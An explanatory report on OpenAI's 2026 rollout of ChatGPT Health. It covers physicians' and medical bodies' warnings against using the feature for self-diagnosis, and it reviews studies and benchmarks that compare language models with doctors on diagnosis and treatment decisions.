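# Physicians' warnings about relying on ChatGPT Health for diagnosis

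## What ChatGPT Health is and what OpenAI launched in July 2026

ChatGPT Health is a feature of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. It lets people connect their medical records and the health data on their phones, which ChatGPT can then use in its answers. OpenAI gave it to a small group of users in January 2026 and began opening it to all adult users in the United States on 23 July 2026. Since July its official name has been "Health in ChatGPT". Doctors in the US and Europe responded by warning that people would use it to diagnose themselves and that its answers can be wrong or inconsistent. They wanted its explanations to lead to a doctor's visit rather than replace it.

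### Explaining, diagnosing and triage

ChatGPT runs on a large language model ("model" for short), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. For health questions, those people include physicians. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had given feedback over 600,000 times by January. The model produces answers from what a person types or uploads and, with ChatGPT Health, from parts of that person's record, without examining them. The same process produces right and wrong answers, and a wrong answer can read just as smoothly as a right one.

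People use ChatGPT Health for explanation, diagnosis and triage, which are quite different tasks. For example, a woman's blood test might show low ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Explaining the result means telling her what ferritin is and that a low value usually points to low iron stores, which is true of nearly anyone with that result. Diagnosis means deciding which condition she in particular has. Heavy periods, coeliac disease or a bleeding bowel tumour could each cause low ferritin. Doctors call such a list of candidates a differential diagnosis, and they narrow it by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering more tests. Triage means deciding how urgently she needs care and where she should get it: the emergency department tonight, an appointment this week, or neither.

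The line between diagnosis and other uses is less clear in practice. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists several acceptable, low-stakes uses of chatbots, including translating jargon, summarizing test results, preparing questions for a visit and brainstorming possible causes of symptoms. The last of these is a differential diagnosis. A patient who asks for possible causes and then settles on the likeliest one has made a diagnosis, even if the chatbot didn't call its answer one.

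### From a separate space to every conversation

OpenAI opened the January version to a limited number of early users from a waitlist while it refined the product. Their health chats, files and connected apps were kept in a separate space within ChatGPT. This space had its own memory (the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user for later chats), and nothing from it carried over into other conversations. Records from US healthcare providers came through b.well, a company that links patient data. OpenAI planned to open the product to everyone "in the coming weeks", but this took 28 weeks.

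By then, OpenAI had removed the separation between ChatGPT Health and the rest of ChatGPT. The company reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that, among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. A member of its health product team told reporters that the separate space "really wasn't working" because people find it hard to keep their health apart from the rest of their lives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The 70% figure describes early testers who had signed up for a health product, so it may not apply to the general public. Still, it is plausible, because health can come up in other conversations, such as when someone looking for a recipe mentions an allergy.

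Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected health data in any conversation when the software treats the data as relevant and the user's permissions allow it. OpenAI gives mild examples, such as suggesting a restaurant that suits a dietary restriction or weekend plans that spare a recent injury. But the same mechanism applies when someone mentions chest tightness during a chat about work. Users can still manage their accounts and look through their records in the Health tab in the sidebar.

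### How records connect, and who decides when ChatGPT uses them

At launch, the feature was available on the web and iPhones to logged-in users aged 18 and over, on both free and paid plans. Users could connect Apple Health, which gathers data from the iPhone, Apple Watch and fitness apps. They could also connect their records from hospital systems that use Epic or Oracle Health, two large suppliers of electronic health records, and link One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics, and Function Health, which sells laboratory testing. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, the feature now also works on Android and in the ChatGPT desktop app.

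To connect a hospital account, users find their provider in a list, sign in and give consent. The data takes a few minutes to arrive, or longer if the medical history is long. Users then review their conditions and medications, remove what no longer applies and add what is missing, including family history. OpenAI warns that the imported record may be incomplete or out of date; for example, a drug can stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Corrections change the profile in ChatGPT but not the hospital's record.

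A whole record also differs from what one doctor sends another. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who has written on the subject in the medical journal JAMA, gave Harvard Law Today the example of a patient with a new breast mass. Her doctor sends the surgeon the imaging, the pathology report and the relevant history, but leaves out psychiatric notes from ten years ago. That selection protects her privacy and directs the surgeon's attention. With a connected record, the software selects what is relevant. Cohen added that nobody had yet studied exactly this situation, in which a person hands over an entire record and gets a response. OpenAI had partly addressed this kind of concern in its launch post, which describes extensive testing by physicians with connected data before release but gives no figures from those tests.

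At the July launch, ChatGPT showed a prompt before it used connected data, and the user could allow this once or always. On 14 September OpenAI changed the default for new connections, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT now uses the data whenever it is relevant and shows a prompt only before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a friend. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already switched the prompts off. Users can restore the prompts by choosing "Always ask" in the settings.

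Since 28 September, users have been able to tap a laboratory result in the Health tab and get a personal explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT can now also send unprompted updates, for instance when a new record arrives. A patient could therefore read ChatGPT's explanation of a test result before hearing from the doctor who ordered it.

### Which models give the answers

ChatGPT Health is a feature, and OpenAI keeps changing the model that runs it. At the July launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant. In June, OpenAI had said in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that this model was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care, asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health, based partly on HealthBench Professional, its own test of hard health tasks.

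OpenAI soon changed both arrangements. In early August it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for users of the free plan and of Go, the cheapest paid plan (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*), and gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated Sol. In October it moved Plus and Pro to GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go to GPT-6 Luna. In late November it began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chats, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026). A Plus or Pro subscriber who asks about a blood test in early December 2026 is therefore probably getting an answer from GPT-6.2 Sol, and a free user one from GPT-6 Luna or a successor. Some users can also choose how long the model reasons before it answers, so two people asking on the same day may be using different settings.

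The evidence is hard to interpret because a study of ChatGPT Health from the spring of 2026 tested a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Newer models may well have fixed some of the faults that researchers found, but researchers need to show this for each fault. Some of the faults may also come from what patients leave out of their questions, which a better model can only partly make up for.

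### The disclaimer, the audience and the press briefing

OpenAI has said since its first announcement in January that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and the phrase is still on the help page. In the July launch post, which was a little softer, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can make mistakes, stated that it does not replace the judgment of medical professionals, and encouraged people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

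OpenAI said in July that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. The daily figure in January was more than 40 million people, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

The 300 million figure covers anyone who asks ChatGPT a health question, with or without connected records, including people who want a healthier routine or help preparing for an appointment. It therefore doesn't measure how many people use ChatGPT Health or try to diagnose themselves. The January count was worldwide, and July's presumably is too. OpenAI has not said how many of these people describe a symptom and ask what is causing it. If one in a hundred did, three million people a week would be using the chatbot for something close to the purpose the disclaimer rules out.

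The disclaimer mentions diagnosis and treatment but not triage, even though OpenAI openly trains its models to recognize when a person needs urgent care. According to Fierce Healthcare, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters at the press briefing for the July launch that the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed. Alexander said the models also avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. Both figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and they are strong claims about triage from a company that also tells people to rely on professionals.

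Alexander reportedly went further at the same event, claiming that OpenAI's models could now reason at a level "better than clinician level". Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, then qualified this, pointing to individual studies rather than a robust head-to-head comparison. The exchange comes from AInauten's *OpenAI is making big claims as it rolls out ChatGPT Health*, a news digest's summary of a report in The Verge. Fierce Healthcare quotes Alexander at length but does not include the remark, so its exact wording is less certain than the 99% figures. Singhal's qualification matters because a model can outscore doctors on a set of written cases without anyone having compared the two on the same patients, whose accounts can be vague or incomplete.

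Alexander's broader argument was about access. The average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, Alexander told the reporters, and afterwards people have to make sense of scattered information by themselves. Asked about a Florida man's lawsuit over delayed care, Alexander said that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. Many of the doctors who worry about the tool would accept the point about access, but they are mostly concerned about what happens when a patient has the chatbot's answer and no appointment.

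### Privacy and where people can use it

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds hospitals and doctors' offices but generally does not cover records that patients give to a chatbot, as Cohen explained to Harvard Law Today. OpenAI does not describe the product as HIPAA compliant, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Users rely largely on OpenAI's own promises for protection, and one of those has changed. In July the company promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, it still does not train on the synced records themselves, but it may train on users' conversations that refer to them unless they turn off "Improve the model for everyone". Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center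 (EPIC), had warned in January that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026).

OpenAI limited the July launch to the United States, and as of early December the help page still lists only US users as eligible. The January test had been open to people in some other countries, but not to those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. European doctors who commented in July were therefore discussing a product that their patients could not officially use, and still cannot. Those patients can, however, type their symptoms into ordinary ChatGPT or upload a laboratory report by hand. Warnings about self-diagnosis with a chatbot already apply in Europe, but warnings about connected records would apply only if ChatGPT Health launches there.

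## What doctors and medical bodies said about the launch

Most of the comments on ChatGPT Health came from individual doctors, many of whom spoke in January 2026, when OpenAI announced the first version. That version was a small test in a separate space, whereas the July version can draw on a user's records in any conversation. Several other doctors were talking about chatbots in general. Searches in English and Slovenian found no CNN report on the July rollout and no statement about it from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia (Zdravniška zbornica Slovenije), though either may exist.

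### The first days after the launch

Two days after the launch, health and AI experts discussed the pros and cons in CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*. Odoğlu (2026) reported their warnings in Turkish the same day in *ChatGPT sağlık hizmeti vermeye başlıyor*, drawing on the CBS report. According to Odoğlu, the experts attributed the heavy demand for health chatbots to the trouble people have getting care. They warned that models sometimes give wrong, misleading or even dangerous medical guidance, and agreed that a doctor should check whatever a chatbot tells a patient.

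Odoğlu named none of these experts and did not separate the physicians from the rest, so the report is weak evidence of what doctors thought. Its headline, which means "ChatGPT is starting to provide health care", seems inconsistent with OpenAI's position, included later in the report, that ChatGPT is not a doctor and cannot replace professional care or diagnosis.

A journalist also warned Slovenian readers that week. In *Umetna inteligenca namesto zdravnika?* ("Artificial intelligence instead of a doctor?"), published in the daily Primorske novice on 27 July, Sakalić (2026) advised readers to treat a chatbot as a well-read friend who points them in the right direction. Sakalić, who cited no doctor and was writing about chatbots in general, argued that a chatbot can't diagnose a person because it has no access to their full medical history, medications or symptoms. ChatGPT Health can have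 a good deal of information about a person's history and medications, but people in Slovenia cannot officially use it, so the argument still holds for them.

Sakalić also advises readers not to use AI at all for the results of important diagnostic or screening tests, because it will list the worst possibilities and cause needless panic. This advice is more debatable, since these are the results patients most want to understand while they wait for an appointment.

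### Where medical associations stood

In April, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, called for a regulatory crackdown on chatbots and wellness AI, according to *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT (Aguilar, 2026). This official position covers a whole class of products and came three months before the wide release of ChatGPT Health in July.

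The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of the chatbot for searching medical evidence, writing to insurance companies and summarizing patient records. OpenAI was seeking doctors as users in the same week that their largest association was asking for tighter rules on chatbots.

The Czech Medical Association's society for artificial intelligence and digital technologies in medicine has issued a statement on patients' use of large language models in general. The society holds that the models do not replace a medical examination or clinical judgment, and that nobody may treat them as a replacement unless they are certified as medical devices. This is stricter than most of what individual doctors said, because an uncertified chatbot could not stand in for a doctor even if its answers were excellent. OpenAI doesn't ask anyone to treat ChatGPT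 Health as a replacement for a doctor, since its disclaimer rules out diagnosis and treatment.

Other medical organizations published views without adopting them as policy. A blog post on the AAFP's website argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT Health cannot diagnose and triage safely if they only process the incomplete information patients give them. To do so safely, the post argued, they would have to get much better at asking questions that bring out facts a patient may not realize are relevant.

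On 22 January, Liotta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health* that Australian GPs were divided over the product's first release. The article appeared in newsGP, the news service of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. In March, the Medical Journal of Australia's news site published an article with a much more alarming headline, *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk* (Haxton, 2026). Haxton interviewed Julie Ayre, a researcher at the Sydney Health Literacy Lab, who said that Australians were rapidly turning to AI with their health questions. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia at the time, so Ayre's research concerned other AI tools and cannot show that ChatGPT Health had put any Australian's life at risk.

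### Doctors who want patients to use it

Jordan Dale, a hospital physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist in Texas, made the fullest case for the tool of any practicing doctor after the July launch. His AI role means he is hardly neutral, but he also sees patients who bring him chatbot answers. Benton (2026) interviewed him in September for *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*.

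Dale's first reason is that a new patient can wait weeks or even months to see a primary care physician, and it makes sense to him that people would look for answers in the meantime. AI tools can also explain a CT scan report or a heart tracing in plain language before the doctor calls. He thinks it is "a positive thing" if the tools get patients to engage in their own care.

Dale's condition is that patients walk him through the conversation. If a patient reports only the chatbot's conclusion, he can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the patient left something out, but he often can if he sees the questions. He would eventually like these tools connected to a health system, so that a patient could go straight from the chatbot to a virtual visit with someone who can prescribe drugs or order an X-ray.

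Doctors made similar arguments about access in January. Danielle Bitterman, a radiation oncologist who leads work on data science and AI at Mass General Brigham Digital in Boston, thought the huge number of health questions reflected an unmet need. Bitterman said people struggle to see a doctor or find medical information, and some distrust the medical system. This explains why people use chatbots but doesn't show that the answers are good. It does affect what chatbots should be compared with, because someone with no appointment is choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and nothing.

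Sina Bari, a surgeon who also works on health AI at the data company iMerit, was more enthusiastic, telling TechCrunch after the first announcement, "I think it's great." Patients were already asking ChatGPT about their health, so Bari thought it better to give them a formal product that protected their information and had some safeguards. Patients still ask, but the point about protection is somewhat weaker since OpenAI dropped the separate space and loosened its promise about training.

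Ligia Kornowska of Poland's AI in Health Coalition also acknowledged that people already ask chatbots about their health, but reached a less favourable conclusion. In XYZ's *ChatGPT Health*, Kornowska warned that AI's answers are not always true, but called a ban on health questions to chatbots extreme and "practically unworkable". Kornowska would prefer patients to use validated medical AI under their own doctor's supervision. Kornowska co-founded Data Lake, a company that works with medical data, and may therefore have a commercial interest in health AI.

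Two American academics were cautiously positive about the first release. In Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data*, Peter Chang, a radiology and computer science professor at the University of California, Irvine, called it a "step in the right direction" toward more personalized care but advised users to be skeptical of any AI-generated medical advice. David Liebovitz, an expert on AI in medicine at Northwestern University, weighed the pros and cons in Northwestern Now's *When it comes to health care, how can AI help — or hurt* (2026). The university's summary lists help understanding health data as the main benefit and the lack of HIPAA protection as the main drawback.

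*The benefits of AI in health care outweigh potential hazards* (Riddle, 2026), published by the radio network NPR on 19 January, attributed that view to many experts in its headline. The article covered AI across medicine, with ChatGPT Health as one example, so experts who hold that view could still have doubts about patients using AI unsupervised.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, sometimes puts the same information into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and feels "a little bit more secure" when they agree, according to AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice*. This probably works better for Wachter than for most patients, because two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, and a doctor is more likely to notice it.

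Patients seem to want roughly the division of labor that these doctors describe. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites an October survey by the Pew Research Center in which about 78% of Americans were open to AI translating medical information for patients, but 47% thought AI would damage relationships between doctors and patients. These are views in principle, and people may act differently when they have a new symptom in the middle of the night.

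### What the critics were worried about

The doctors' warnings often run together in news reports, but they make different claims and need different evidence.

**ChatGPT Health can be wrong about what a patient has.** Andrew Elnazir, a dentist, told Tanatarova in December that some patients arrive worried that they will need a lot of dental work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth. The chatbot may mistake a stain for a cavity, for example. Alberta Doctors' Digest, a magazine for doctors in the Canadian province, opened its article on ChatGPT Health with a more serious error, in which a man became psychotic after ChatGPT suggested replacing table salt with sodium bromide. In both examples, the chatbot wasn't connected to the patient's medical records.

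Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, gave Tanatarova a hypothetical example of an answer that could be accurate but incomplete. Someone who types that they are tired all the time and asks which supplements help will probably get a list of iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D, but may not be prompted to consider thyroid problems, anemia, sleep apnea or depression. A current model may well mention some of those conditions. But a doctor would probably notice, before answering, that the patient has asked the wrong question.

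The most common warning, from supporters as well as critics, was that ChatGPT Health lacks an examination and the patient's full story. When Dale looked through the chats of patients who had received a different diagnosis from an AI tool, he found that some had forgotten to list all their medications. In other cases, he had to ask whether the pain went away when the patient made a certain movement. He told Benton that the AI often gets only "a snippet of your situation".

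Connected records would help with the first of Dale's examples but probably not the second. ChatGPT Health can import a medication list, although the list may be out of date. A patient's record is unlikely to show whether a pain eases with a particular movement, because nobody has asked yet. The model would have to ask, and the patient would have to do the movement properly and describe the result. Wachter, speaking of chatbots in general, expects them to get really good once they become "a little bit more doctor-ish" in how they go back and forth with patients.

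Aftab Siddiqui, a consultant plastic surgeon, told Tanatarova that two people with seemingly identical symptoms may have very different existing conditions, and that a clinician takes their history and lifestyle into account. This is a good objection to a chatbot that knows only the symptoms, but a weaker one to ChatGPT Health, since the feature's whole purpose is to use a patient's history.

**It answers inconsistently.** The AAFP post described a study in which slight changes in how people worded a question or which symptom they stressed frequently led to dramatically different advice. Fierce Healthcare's report on the July launch also mentioned inconsistent advice, citing published studies. Doctors talking about their own patients hardly brought it up, perhaps because a patient usually arrives with one answer to one question, and the doctor can't know what the chatbot would have told the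 same person an hour later.

Ethan Goh, who directs a network at Stanford Medicine that evaluates health AI, told STAT in January that "patients are going to over-trust" ChatGPT Health because its makers had designed it to "drive engagement". Smithsonian Magazine repeated the remark. In February, MDLinx's *Ready or not, ‘ChatGPT Health’ has entered the exam room* also raised the concern that patients may rely on the product for more than OpenAI built it to offer.

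Critics also often complain that chatbots sound more certain than they should. Goh's point was slightly different, because he was describing what patients believe, but a fluent and confident answer can lead patients to trust it too much. Personal data could have the same effect, since an answer that mentions the user's own blood test may seem more authoritative than a general one even if it is no more accurate. OpenAI's work on getting its models to explain uncertainty addresses the tone of the answers, but it may do little about the trust that comes from personal data.

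In January, a physician quoted as Dr. Block said in Becker's' *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians* that giving patients unfettered access could worsen the "Dr. Google effect", in which they misunderstand or misuse their own health information. The article also cited a 2025 Physicians Foundation survey in which 61% of doctors said that medical misinformation had influenced their patients at least moderately over the past year. The survey predates ChatGPT Health, so it shows how big the problem already was but not whether the product makes it worse.

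**ChatGPT Health may delay care.** Dale raised this concern about rural patients, who may wonder whether a symptom justifies a long drive to a doctor. He said they shouldn't rely on these tools alone if putting off care would be risky. But these patients may be asking the chatbot because they don't know whether waiting is risky.

During launch week, the Florida man who blames ChatGPT for delayed treatment of a blood clot in his lungs asked a court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe, Fierce Healthcare reported. His own case dates from 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed.

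**It may frighten people for no good reason.** Elnazir's dental patients are one example. Another comes from Lyubov Simeonova, a Bulgarian oncologist, who said on television in September that almost every patient checks their symptoms online before coming in. Simeonova described young women who lose a little more blood than usual during a period and then imagine something more serious, according to *Медици* (2026), a report on the Bulgarian health site Zdrave.net. Becker's *Physicians react to OpenAI’s ChatGPT Health launch*, which collected eight physicians' views in January, also included anxiety among the concerns.

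Doctors' anecdotes probably overrepresent false alarms relative to delays in care. When a chatbot frightens a patient needlessly, the patient books an appointment and the dentist or oncologist sees the mistake at once. Patients it wrongly reassures stay at home, and if they come in later, the doctor may never learn that a chatbot was involved. People also have little reason to remember cases where the chatbot was right.

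The table shows who made each claim and whether it was about ChatGPT Health or about chatbots and other AI tools in general. Dale is in the first column because the interview was about ChatGPT Health, although he mostly spoke of "AI tools".

| Claim | Made about ChatGPT Health | Made about chatbots or AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| It can be wrong about what a patient has | Unnamed experts relayed by Odoğlu (July) | Kornowska (January); Ali and Elnazir (December) |
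| It lacks an examination or the full story | Dale (September); AAFP blog post | Wachter; Siddiqui (December); Czech medical society |
| It answers inconsistently | None of the named doctors | AAFP blog post |
| People will trust or rely on it too much | Goh and Block (January) | None of the named doctors |
| It may delay care | Dale (September) | None of the named doctors |
| It may cause needless alarm | Physicians in Becker's (January) | Simeonova (September); Elnazir (December) |

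Only the Czech society's entry is an official position. The AMA is missing because its April call for regulation does not fit neatly under any one of these claims.

### How far the two sides disagree

The doctors who welcomed ChatGPT Health and those who warned about it mostly agree on what patients should do with it. Ali told Tanatarova that AI is useful for getting ready to see a doctor but "a poor place to end" an appointment. Dale would probably not object to that, and neither would Jillian Foglesong Stabile, a physician who has seen AI help in her own work. Foglesong Stabile argued in November in *A Doctor's Take* (2026) that AI can be a helpful tool but should not take the place of a doctor.

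They differ more over what patients will do. Goh and Block expect people to go beyond the intended use despite the disclaimer. Bari and Kornowska say, in effect, that people were already doing so and that nobody can stop them. Both could be right. Jeffries (2026) reports in *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* that by October, large hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai were adapting to patients who arrive with diagnoses and questions from AI. Patients who arrive with a diagnosis have used the chatbot for more than explanation, but they have also come to see a doctor.

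Part of OpenAI's response to critics came from Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician on its staff who helps lead its physician network. She told reporters at the July briefing that it isn't enough for a model to answer textbook questions well. OpenAI also has to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified", she said, according to Fierce Healthcare. Physicians write realistic health scenarios for these tests, along with criteria for a good response. OpenAI now also runs such tests with connected health data.

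Hicks therefore conceded the point that Dale and the AAFP post make about incomplete accounts, and said that OpenAI is working on the problem. The approach seems sensible, but a physician who writes a deliberately vague scenario may still include clues that a real patient may leave out. Hicks herself described the testing with connected data as one step on a "ladder" of evidence that the company has not yet completed.

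## How accurate the models are when given the full facts

Physicians warn that ChatGPT Health gets diagnoses wrong. Researchers can test this by giving a model a complete written case, so that the result doesn't depend on what a patient leaves out. On such tests, the best models of the past two years have diagnosed about as well as doctors, and often better. The 2026 studies that found many faulty answers mostly used weaker models, misleading questions or cases with much of the information missing. None of this research tested ChatGPT Health with a user's connected records.

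### How researchers score a diagnosis

Most tests use written cases whose diagnosis the researchers already know. Some are invented cases, called vignettes, and others describe real patients. The model or doctor reads the case and writes a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible conditions, usually with the most likely first. They may also have to choose a final diagnosis. Physicians then grade the answers, ideally without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

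The Bond score, a common scale for rating lists of possible diagnoses, runs from 0 to 5. A list gets 5 if the exact diagnosis appears anywhere on it, 4 if something very close does, and 0 if nothing on it comes close. If the woman with low ferritin turns out to have coeliac disease, a list that puts heavy periods first and coeliac disease fifth would score 5, but a patient who remembers only the first item would have the wrong answer.

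A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of measure. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult New England Journal of Medicine cases, which typically run to more than 1,000 words. The right diagnosis was among the model's ten suggestions in 42% of cases but came first in only 12%. To grade so many answers, the team used another model it had trained to imitate physicians' scoring. The researchers suspect that a model can often match a few details about a patient to a typical case, and that the usual grading rewards good guesses.

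### Models and doctors on the same cases

The strongest evidence that models can match doctors comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in April. The researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, on 143 of the New England Journal's case conferences, real cases that have been used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 101 of the cases, the model did better on both measures than physicians from an earlier study.

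The journal had published these cases, so the model might have memorized some of them. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. That gap could easily be due to chance, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result.

The same researchers then used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full version of o1 and two experienced physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis for each patient at three points in the visit, using only the text in the record. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from a model. The table shows how often the lists from each source contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

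| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers used these records unedited, which makes the test more realistic than one based on teaching cases. But nurses and doctors had written the records, so trained staff had already decided what to ask and what to write down. The two physicians were also at a disadvantage compared with their normal work, because they couldn't see or examine the patients.

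Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought the paper excellent but its press release too optimistic. The release claimed that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Carneiro pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage patients in real time. The team seems to have grown more careful. It posted an earlier version in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but dropped "Superhuman" from the title for *Science*.

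In the Science paper, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must rule out. On a set of teaching cases, its lists included a median of 92% of them. A model that is better at naming rare diseases may therefore be no safer on the conditions that kill people quickly.

Google's system AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a harder task because it had to collect the facts itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. The researchers checked each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and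 had placed it in the top three in 75% of cases. Graders who didn't know who had written each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and those of the patients' own clinicians.

Of these studies, this one is probably the closest to how people use a health chatbot, but its patients were in some ways easier cases than the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The clinicians had also received AMIE's transcript, including its possible diagnoses, before the appointment. Some may have borrowed from it, which would make their lists of diagnoses look more like AMIE's.

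Similarly, Microsoft's AI correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

### Choosing a treatment

In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, the University of Virginia physician Andrew Parsons responds to results like these by arguing that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job. The other half is deciding what to do, and he says doctors are still better at that. He gives the example of two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and sexual side effects, or have regular tests and treat the tumor only if it grows. One man is otherwise healthy and can't bear to wait, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him far more than the tumor does, so his doctor recommends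 monitoring.

ChatGPT Health could find the heart failure in a connected medical record, but it probably wouldn't find that the second man had watched a friend come out of radiation "diminished". His doctor knew this and took it into account.

Parsons argued this without reporting a measurement. The best measured support comes from the AMIE study, in which graders also compared AMIE's treatment plans with clinicians' plans. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's plans were for research only, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

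In two studies using written cases, AI models scored higher than physicians. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases with questions about what to do next, and its median score was 89%. Physicians who had answered the same questions in an earlier study scored 34% with their usual reference sources and 41% with help from GPT-4. In September, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reported a smaller gap on 150 primary care cases. For initial treatment, physicians scored 61.2 out of 100, against 73.2 for the GPT model and 86.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. That study's main purpose was to evaluate Doctorina, a commercial system, which scored 83.7.

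The 89% figure is probably too high. When Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5 on five questions from the same set of cases, it earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of them after reading no more than about 40 words of the case. They think the questions may reveal key details. Such a test can't measure the ability to weigh one patient's circumstances against another's.

Older models given all the facts were much worse at recommending what to do than at diagnosis. In an Oxford experiment, they identified the condition with 95% accuracy but recommended the right action only a little over 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The likely reason, according to Danielle Bitterman in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), is that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and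 get far less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

When models fall short of doctors on these decisions, they often recommend too much care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most models matched clinicians on basic choices, such as whether a patient could manage at home, but most also escalated care unnecessarily more often than clinicians did. Peter Brodeur, who co-wrote the Science paper, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. So there is decent evidence that doctors are better at avoiding unnecessary care, but not that they make better treatment decisions in general.

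### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's own evidence rests partly on HealthBench Professional, a test it released in April 2026 along with ChatGPT for Clinicians. The test has 525 tasks of the kind clinicians bring to ChatGPT. About half ask for help with a diagnosis or treatment, and most of the rest involve writing documents or finding research. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, deliberately made the test difficult. Hard examples are about 3.5 times as common in it as in the pool they drew from, and about a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail.

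Physicians write the grading criteria for each task in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a hypothetical question about which drug to give a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, one criterion could subtract 10 points for recommending an ACE inhibitor, which can harm the fetus, and another could add 6 points for suggesting a safer drug such as labetalol. GPT-5.4 then checks the answer against every criterion. Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points, so a model can't do well just by mentioning everything.

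The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at release, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Physicians with expertise in the relevant specialty, unlimited time and web access, but no AI, scored 43.7. A site that tracks benchmark results now ranks the score of 59 11th in one of its listings, so newer systems seem to have passed it.

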